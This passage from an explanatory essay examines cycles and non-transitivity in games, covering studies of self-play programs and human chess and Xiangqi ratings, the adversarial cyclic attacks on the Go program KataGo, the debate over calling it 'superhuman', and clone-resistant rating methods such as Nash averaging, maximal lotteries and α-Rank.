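Another measure is the number of three-player cycles. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if player $i$ beats player $j$ and 0 otherwise. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $M^3$ is the number of these cycles that include player $i$. In the example, it is 1 for A, B and C and 0 for S and W. Counting only three-player cycles is enough to detect whether any cycle exists, at least when no two players are exactly level, because Bertrand and colleagues prove that three of the players in any longer cycle then form a cycle themselves.

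### Computer players on small boards

Tic-tac-toe has about $10^{567}$ different strategies, so nobody can test them all. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues created 2,000 players from standard search programs. They varied the amount of search to get different strengths, and the random seed to get different behaviour at the same strength. Some players tried to lose. Many had identical results, and removing the duplicates left an average of about 1,000 players per game.

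They did this for tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and small versions of the board games Hex, Quoridor and Go. For StarCraft II they used the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's league. In all of these games, the clusters were largest at medium strength. In Colonel Blotto, however, the clusters kept growing towards the top, so the pattern isn't automatic.

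The researchers also simulated training with players from these tables, repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a group with a player that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, but groups above a certain size almost always reached the strongest strategies.

The way the researchers made the players probably explains part of the narrow top. A program that searches nine moves ahead can search tic-tac-toe to the end of the game, so its random seed should never matter. Its fifty copies would play identically and count as one player. A program with a shallower search falls back on random moves, so its fifty copies can all differ.

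Czarnecki and colleagues also show that random numbers can produce the same shape. They give each imaginary player a strength drawn from a bell curve and add random noise to every pairing. Most players end up near the middle, and so do most of the cycles. A bulge in the middle may therefore be partly due to more of the sampled players being there.

The Go results are also a poor guide to Go as people play it, because the boards were only 3×3 and 4×4. The cyclic attack on KataGo works only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

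### Human chess and Xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between people. They collected over a billion records from two chess servers, Lichess and FICS. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, so each year's results use about 1.44 million games. They grouped players into bins by narrow rating range and treated each bin as one strategy. Each entry in their table is the average result between two bins, with both colours counted equally.

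In every year from 2013 to 2020, the largest clusters and the most three-way cycles were at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players are also rated. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be one reason players get stuck there, since they would have to learn to beat many different styles. They didn't follow individual players to test this.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from the website PlayOK. It also finds the most non-transitivity at middling ratings.

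For pairs of bins that never met, both studies used the score that Elo's formula predicts. Results that follow the formula can't form a cycle. The highest and lowest bins have the fewest players, so they probably have the most missing results. If so, the ends of the scale would look transitive whether or not they are.

Chance can also create cycles even when there are many games. Suppose three neighbouring bins are 20 points apart and follow Elo's formula exactly. If each pair plays 100 games with no draws, the results will still show a cycle about one time in ten. A single cluster could contain about 50 of the chess bins, so the bins must be narrow, and some of the measured cycles are probably noise. The Xiangqi table has far fewer games, so even with only 20 bins, each of the 190 pairs would have around 50 games.

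Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program, saved at different points in its self-play. Each version beat the next in the cycle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. The paper's text misprints the last pairing. Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, the 95% interval for the 54% result is 44% to 64%, so the cycle may not be real.

The researchers' own program, JiangJun, trains against a mixture of earlier versions of itself, as in the method called policy-space response oracles. An opponent trained to beat JiangJun won 8.41% of games, compared with 25.53% for one trained to beat the ordinary AlphaZero-style program. This fits the idea that training against varied opponents makes a program harder to exploit, but both figures are only lower bounds on how often the best possible opponent would win.

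### Results between individual players

Grouping players by rating hides any cycles between players in the same group. Bertrand and colleagues avoided this by studying individual players. They used more than 4.7 million Lichess chess games between over 40,000 highly rated players, and more than 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games between about 20,000 players.

They split each table into components, each either fully transitive or fully cyclic, and prove that at most one component can be transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive. Chess met this test when they kept only pairs of players who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

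Chess also looked less transitive with fewer games per pair, as expected if some of the apparent cycles were due to chance. The result is good evidence that a ranking describes these chess players fairly well. But smaller cyclic components could remain, and people who play each other more than 80 times are an unusual sample.

Hamilton and colleagues propose a statistic for how non-transitive a game is, based on the advantage each player has over every other player. They tested it on simulated data, so it doesn't yet show how common cycles are in real games. Under the theory behind it, any departure from Elo's formula also counts as non-transitivity, even where there is no cycle.

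Their result that ratings can depend on who plays whom raises another problem for the chess and Xiangqi studies of human players. Online players usually meet opponents with similar ratings, and a different pairing system might change the measure of strength these studies use.

### What the attacks on KataGo do to the hypothesis

Wang and colleagues say they found significant non-transitivity at the top, where the hypothesis predicts little. One could reply that the hypothesis is about the ranking of whole clusters, so one weak strategy can still beat one strong one. Whether this reply is right depends on which other players are in the table.

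Suppose an adversary, V, joins the five players in the example. V beats S and W but loses to A, B and C. No player now beats all the others, and the equilibrium gives S and V probability 1/3 each, and A, B and C probability 1/9 each. These five players form the first cluster and W forms the second. Adding V changes the cluster sizes from 1, 3 and 1 to 5 and 1, so the largest cluster is now at the top. The number of three-player cycles rises from one to four.

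If we add T, a player level with S but without the weakness, T beats everyone else, including V. The top cluster becomes S and T, followed by A, B and C, then V, then W. V still beats S every time, but the top cluster as a whole beats V because T does, so the reply is correct in this case.

A player like T exists in theory because perfect play exists, but nobody has built one. The program that went through nine rounds of attack and defence beats the original adversary, but the adversary beats the "Latest" network, which in turn beats the defended program. The three form a cycle, so a table of them would put them all in one cluster.

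The reply does not defend a stricter version of the hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues use as a simplified model. This version divides strategies into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle must lie within a single layer. Anyone who loses to KataGo but beats its adversary forms a cycle with the two of them, so all these people belong in KataGo's layer. The adversary plays at about 17 kyu, so that layer would include most club players and professionals, and the top of the model would not be narrow if KataGo is near it.

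The attacks do not rule out that cycles become rare close to perfect play, because KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its rating suggests. It is also plausible that cycles are less common among strong players who all play in ordinary ways, although the evidence from human records is weak. But the attacks show that a high rating is not enough to put a program in the narrow part of the spinning top. A program's strength in ordinary games is therefore a poor reason to assume that self-play has removed its important weaknesses.

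### Strategies that nobody has tried

Game records contain only strategies that people or programs chose to play. The cyclic attack could have beaten KataGo before anyone trained an adversary, but nobody was using it. It therefore would not have shown up in KataGo's results, even in a larger collection of the same kinds of games.

Human records are especially unlikely to contain such a strategy. People mostly try to win against whoever they meet, and a strategy that beats one strong opponent but loses to amateurs would earn a low rating. Its user would rarely be paired with that opponent. If the two did meet, the chess study would average the result with those of everyone else in the same rating bins. If there were no games between those bins, the study would use Elo's formula to record an expected win for the higher-rated player.

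Leaving one player out of a table can greatly change the number of cycles in it. If a table contains only an engine and 1,000 people who all lose to it, the engine belongs to no cycles. If the table also includes an adversary that beats the engine and loses to all 1,000 people, the engine belongs to 1,000 three-player cycles. The first table was accurate for the players in it, but it gave no indication of how likely such an adversary was.

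Unlike most records of play, AlphaStar's league includes exploiter agents. Czarnecki and colleagues report that non-transitivity emerged in the league as these agents joined.

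## What it can mean to be the strongest player

In a game that fits Elo's formula, the player with the highest rating also has the best average result and no losing record against anyone. When there are cycles, these can be different players. People who call a Go program the strongest may mean that it has the best average result against some field of opponents, that it has no losing record against any known opponent, or that it loses less than any other player to its worst possible opponent.

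### Three claims and the evidence for them

An average result depends on who the opponents are. If opponent $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of the field, player $i$ averages

$$\sum_j w_j P_{ij}$$

Showing that a player has the best average takes games against a fair sample of the field, or ratings that predict such games well. KataGo easily has a better average against human players than any human. It would keep that lead even if many opponents were adversaries. In the three-player example, the engine beats the amateur in 99% of games, the amateur beats the adversary in 99%, and the adversary beats the engine in 97%. If a fraction $q$ of the field are adversaries and the rest are amateurs, the engine averages $0.99 - 0.96q$ and an amateur averages $0.50 + 0.49q$, so the engine stays ahead until $q$ reaches about 0.34.

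The claim that a player has no losing record rests on its head-to-head results against every known opponent. Voting theorists call a candidate who beats every rival one on one a Condorcet winner. KataGo's "Latest" network fails this test, and so does the May 2024 network, which lost 75% of its games to an adversary at 4,096 visits. Later networks have no known losing record, but nobody has published an attack on them. Close results also take many games to settle. The May 2023 network won 53% of games against a retrained adversary, and at that margin a 95% confidence interval excludes an even score only after about 1,100 games.

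The worst-case claim has a problem in theory, because a strong program can be as exploitable as a beginner. A program that always plays the same move in the same situation loses to a perfect opponent when it has the colour that loses under perfect play. With the other colour, unless it plays perfectly, it loses to at least one sequence of moves, which an all-knowing opponent would play every time. Its exploitability is then 1, the same as a beginner's. Some randomness in its moves would lower the figure, though nobody knows by how much.

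Worst-case results can separate strong players from weak ones only if the opponent's resources are limited, as when robustness is defined by how much training an attacker needs. Ranking programs this way would require equally determined attacks on every contender, which nobody has carried out in Go. KataGo has lost badly to its known adversaries, but comparing it with other programs would mostly show which program researchers chose to attack.

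### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

In 2023, after Pelrine's wins, an online post argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs. The author had first written that Go had been "un-solved", but changed the title after readers objected that a solved game is one whose perfect play is known. The main argument, which did not change, was that a strong amateur can learn the cyclic attack and then usually beat the best programs, so those programs are not beyond human ability. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* also treated the flaws as a reason to doubt the label "superhuman".

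The researchers who found the attack kept using the word "superhuman". Their account of the results, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley), says that a system can surpass top professionals "in the common case" and still do worse than an amateur in other cases. Players still use the word too. In *go lives*, the game designer Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about Shin's match in 2026, and Morse called KataGo "100% superhuman".

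One defence of calling KataGo the strongest player is that it still beats everyone who plays normally. This is a claim to the best average result against a field of opponents, and it depends on what "normally" means. If it means playing without an exploit, the claim excludes the people who beat KataGo. It is better to define the field in advance, for example as professionals playing the way they play each other, and KataGo passes that test. But the field can change, because the cyclic attack is public and a professional with prize money at stake could learn it.

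Another defence is that the contest is unequal when a fixed program faces a prepared opponent. Several commenters on the post pointed out that Pelrine had not found the attack himself. A program had found it, using up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Engadget also credited the bot in its headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. The post's author answered that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that if someone used a computer's opening idea to beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player at the time, nobody would say that the computer had beaten him.

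A commenter replied with a more extreme case, in which someone runs a simulation of Carlsen, plays against it millions of times, and learns a winning method from the results. The commenter doubted that this person would really have beaten Carlsen. The author disagreed, because a human can't memorise millions of games. The human has to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it in each new position, which is most of chess skill. But he granted that a trick could be too simple to count, such as two odd opening moves that somehow made Carlsen play at random.

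The decisive advantage against KataGo came from a machine search for weaknesses. Preparation alone doesn't explain its losses, since Shin prepared specifically for his match and still didn't expect to win an even game. Updating the program between contests would make them fairer. KataGo's developers did update it, but Pelrine then beat the December 2023 network by studying a new adversary's games. He could do this partly because the attackers had a frozen copy of each new version to train against.

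It is also hard to tell how a human would fare against the same kind of search, because nobody can play Shin a million times without him changing along the way. Testing a network trained to imitate him wouldn't settle the question, since an attack might exploit the network's mistakes rather than his. The post's author expected that only a grandmaster could exploit any consistent weakness in Carlsen's play. That is plausible, partly because people notice when they keep losing in the same way, but untested.

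The unequal-contest argument is therefore mostly about who deserves credit for the wins. KataGo misevaluated large rings regardless of who discovered the flaw, and Pelrine used no computer help during the games. The post is right that "superhuman" can't mean "no human can beat it", but its title goes too far. Most people in the field use the word to describe strength at ordinary Go, and the attack doesn't make the best humans better than KataGo at that.

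### How the pool changes a rating

Ratings seem to offer a way around these arguments, but they depend on who is in the pool. In the three-player example, averaging the log-odds gave +65 for the engine, 0 for the amateur and −65 for the adversary. Now add a second copy of the adversary, which scores 50% against the first. There are four players, so each average divides by four:

$$\text{amateur: } \frac{-798+798+798}{4} \approx +200$$

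$$\text{each adversary: } \frac{604-798+0}{4} \approx -49 \qquad \text{engine: } \frac{798-604-604}{4} \approx -102$$

The amateur is now rated 302 points above the engine. By Elo's formula, it should score 85% against the engine, but it scores 1%. Fitting the ratings to the players' total scores, as rating programs normally do, gives smaller gaps but the same order (about +89, −4 and −82).

Copying a different player produces a different winner.

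| Player copied | Engine | Amateur | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +65 | 0 | −65 |
| Engine | +49 | −200 | +102 |
| Amateur | +248 | 0 | −248 |
| Adversary | −102 | +200 | −49 |

Each player here gets a higher rating when the pool contains more copies of the one it beats, even though everyone plays everyone equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues warned about this in 2018, because researchers often rate many versions of one program together. If a pool contained all the networks on KataGo's training site and one adversary that beat them all, the adversary would be rated highest by a wide margin.

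### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging. Like the method of Nash clusters, it first finds the equilibrium mixture of players that no player in the table can beat on average. It calculates this mixture from log-odds, then rates each player by its average log-odds against the mixture.

In a three-player cycle, each player's equilibrium weight is proportional to the log-odds of the match between the other two. In Elo points, those log-odds are 798 for the engine, 604 for the amateur and 798 for the adversary, so the weights are about 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36. Against this mixture, the engine gains $0.27 \times 798$ from the amateur and loses $0.36 \times 604$ to the adversary, and the two amounts cancel apart from rounding. The same happens for the other two players, so all three tie at zero. If there are two copies of the adversary, they share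 its weight and the tie remains.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the programs' reported superiority came from a set of games that happened to suit them, and that better-than-human play on Atari had not yet been shown. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging because its weights may fall on just a few tasks, even when other data is plentiful. Nash averaging also ignores how common each kind of opponent is. A thousand identical amateurs count the same as one, although someone choosing a practice partner would care about results against amateurs.

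The ratings can also jump when the result of one match changes slightly. Suppose the engine improves until the adversary wins only 51% of their games. The engine and the adversary then share more than 99% of the weight, and all three players still tie. If the adversary's win rate falls to 49%, the engine gets all the weight, so only results against the engine count. The amateur drops from 0 to −798, although its own results haven't changed. It is now rated far below the adversary (−7), which it beats in 99% of games.

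Maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory, use the same kind of equilibrium but replace log-odds with the margin $M_{ij}$, player $i$'s share of wins minus its share of losses. A maximal lottery is a mixture of players $p$ that does as well as possible against the worst opposing mixture $q$:

$$p^* \in \arg\max_p \min_q\, p^{\top} M q$$

Unlike log-odds, margins stay finite when one player wins every game. In the three-player example, the weights are 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a set of winners rather than a ranking. If one player beats all the others, it gets all the weight.

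Khalaf and colleagues show that a small change in the mix of data can greatly change a maximal lottery. Their robust lottery considers several plausible tables of results and maximises the worst result across them. They apply it to language models, but it could also handle different search settings in Go. Suppose an adversary beats the engine in 91% of games when the engine searches a little and in 5% when it searches a lot, with the other results as before. Pooling the two settings equally gives the adversary 48%, so the maximal lottery always chooses the engine. But an opponent who could also pick the setting would hold that choice to 9%. The robust lottery chooses the engine 71% of the time and the amateur 29%, which guarantees about 36%.

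*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds a separate set of winners for each context. The method was designed for human judgements of AI systems, but it might also be useful in Go. The cyclic adversary wins only on boards of at least 12×12, so the engine would be the only winner on 9×9, while all three players would be among the winners on 19×19. The method also adds a penalty that makes the weights change gradually, which avoids the jumps in Nash averaging.

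Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, use a model of evolution instead. Imagine a population of $m$ individuals who all play the same way, for example like the engine. Occasionally one of them switches to another player's strategy, and others may copy it if it does better. The newcomer eventually takes over or disappears. If its advantage is $\Delta$, the probability that it takes over is

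$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly success attracts imitators. Take $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A newcomer that always beats the current strategy has $\Delta = 2$ and takes over about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for one that is equally good. A player's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run. When $\alpha$ is large, the population ends up in a group of players that no outsider can displace, which *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) calls a Markov-Conley chain.

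With a large $\alpha$, the three players in the example get a third each, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a second copy of the adversary is added, twice as many players can replace the engine. The amateur's score becomes 0.4, and the engine and each adversary get 0.2, so α-Rank doesn't ignore copies. Its main advantage is that it also works for games with more than two players or without strictly opposed interests, where a Nash equilibrium can be too hard to compute.

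Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, handle those games and ignore copies as well. They imagine a referee who draws a combination of strategies $a$ from a distribution $\sigma$ and recommends one strategy to each participant. The deviation gain of strategy $a'$ is how much participant $p$ would gain on average by always using $a'$ and ignoring the referee:

$$\delta_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,[\,G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\,]$$

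Here $G_p$ is the participant's payoff and $a_{-p}$ is what everyone else plays. The method chooses $\sigma$ to make the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach this limit, and repeats this for the rest. Ratings are never above zero, and better strategies have ratings closer to zero. The method adds little for a two-player game like Go, and the three players in the example tie at zero again. Marris and colleagues have in mind cases such as language-model leaderboards, which they treat as a game between two models and a third participant who picks the prompt.

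| Method | Engine, amateur, adversary | After copying the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged log-odds | +65, 0, −65 | −102, +200, −49 each |
| Nash averaging | Three-way tie | Unchanged |
| Maximal lottery (weights) | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | Copies share 0.34 |
| α-Rank | 1/3 each | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 each |
| Deviation ratings | Three-way tie | Unchanged |

### Opponents missing from the pool

Without the adversary in the table, every one of these methods ranks the engine alone at the top. Ignoring copies prevents a method from counting one opponent many times, but the method still can't account for an opponent that nobody has found. Robust lotteries have the same limit, because they reweight existing results.

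The same applies to a table made after a program has been defended against its known adversaries. The table would show the program beating all of them, but *Beyond the Board* reports that new kinds of adversary then beat the defended programs.

These methods are still useful once someone has searched for attacks. If the pool includes an adversary, a clone-proof rating gives weight to results against it, but including fifty versions of it doesn't let those results dominate the ratings. The quality of the ratings then depends on how thorough the search was, which can't be determined from the ratings alone.

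### What to report alongside a rating

A useful report of strength would list the opponents included in the average result and the settings used for every result. For a Go program, the settings include the network, the visits per move, the board size and the rules. The report would also state how much effort went into finding exploits and the best result any attacker obtained. The published attacks on KataGo's May 2024 network would give the following entry.

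| Item | KataGo's May 2024 network |
|---|---|
| Settings | 4,096 and 65,536 visits per move |
| Effort | An adversary continued from an earlier one, costing 9% of the network's own training compute in total; still improving when training stopped |
| Best result for an attacker | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
| Attacks that mostly failed | Earlier ring adversary, 3% at 4,096 visits; gift adversary, no wins in 200 games at 512 visits |

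The note that the adversary was still improving matters because it means 75% and 56% are probably underestimates. If nobody had attacked a program, its entry for effort would be empty, and readers could see that its lack of losses meant little.

Attackers who choose the best of several versions of an adversary should also measure its win rate in new games, because its score in the games used to choose it is likely to be too high. If a researcher tests 20 saved versions for 100 games each, and each has a true win rate of 50%, the best will typically score about 59% by luck.

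Failed training runs belong in the report too. If ten independent runs of one attack all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next run succeeds is still about 26%, and that limit applies only to the same method with the same budget.
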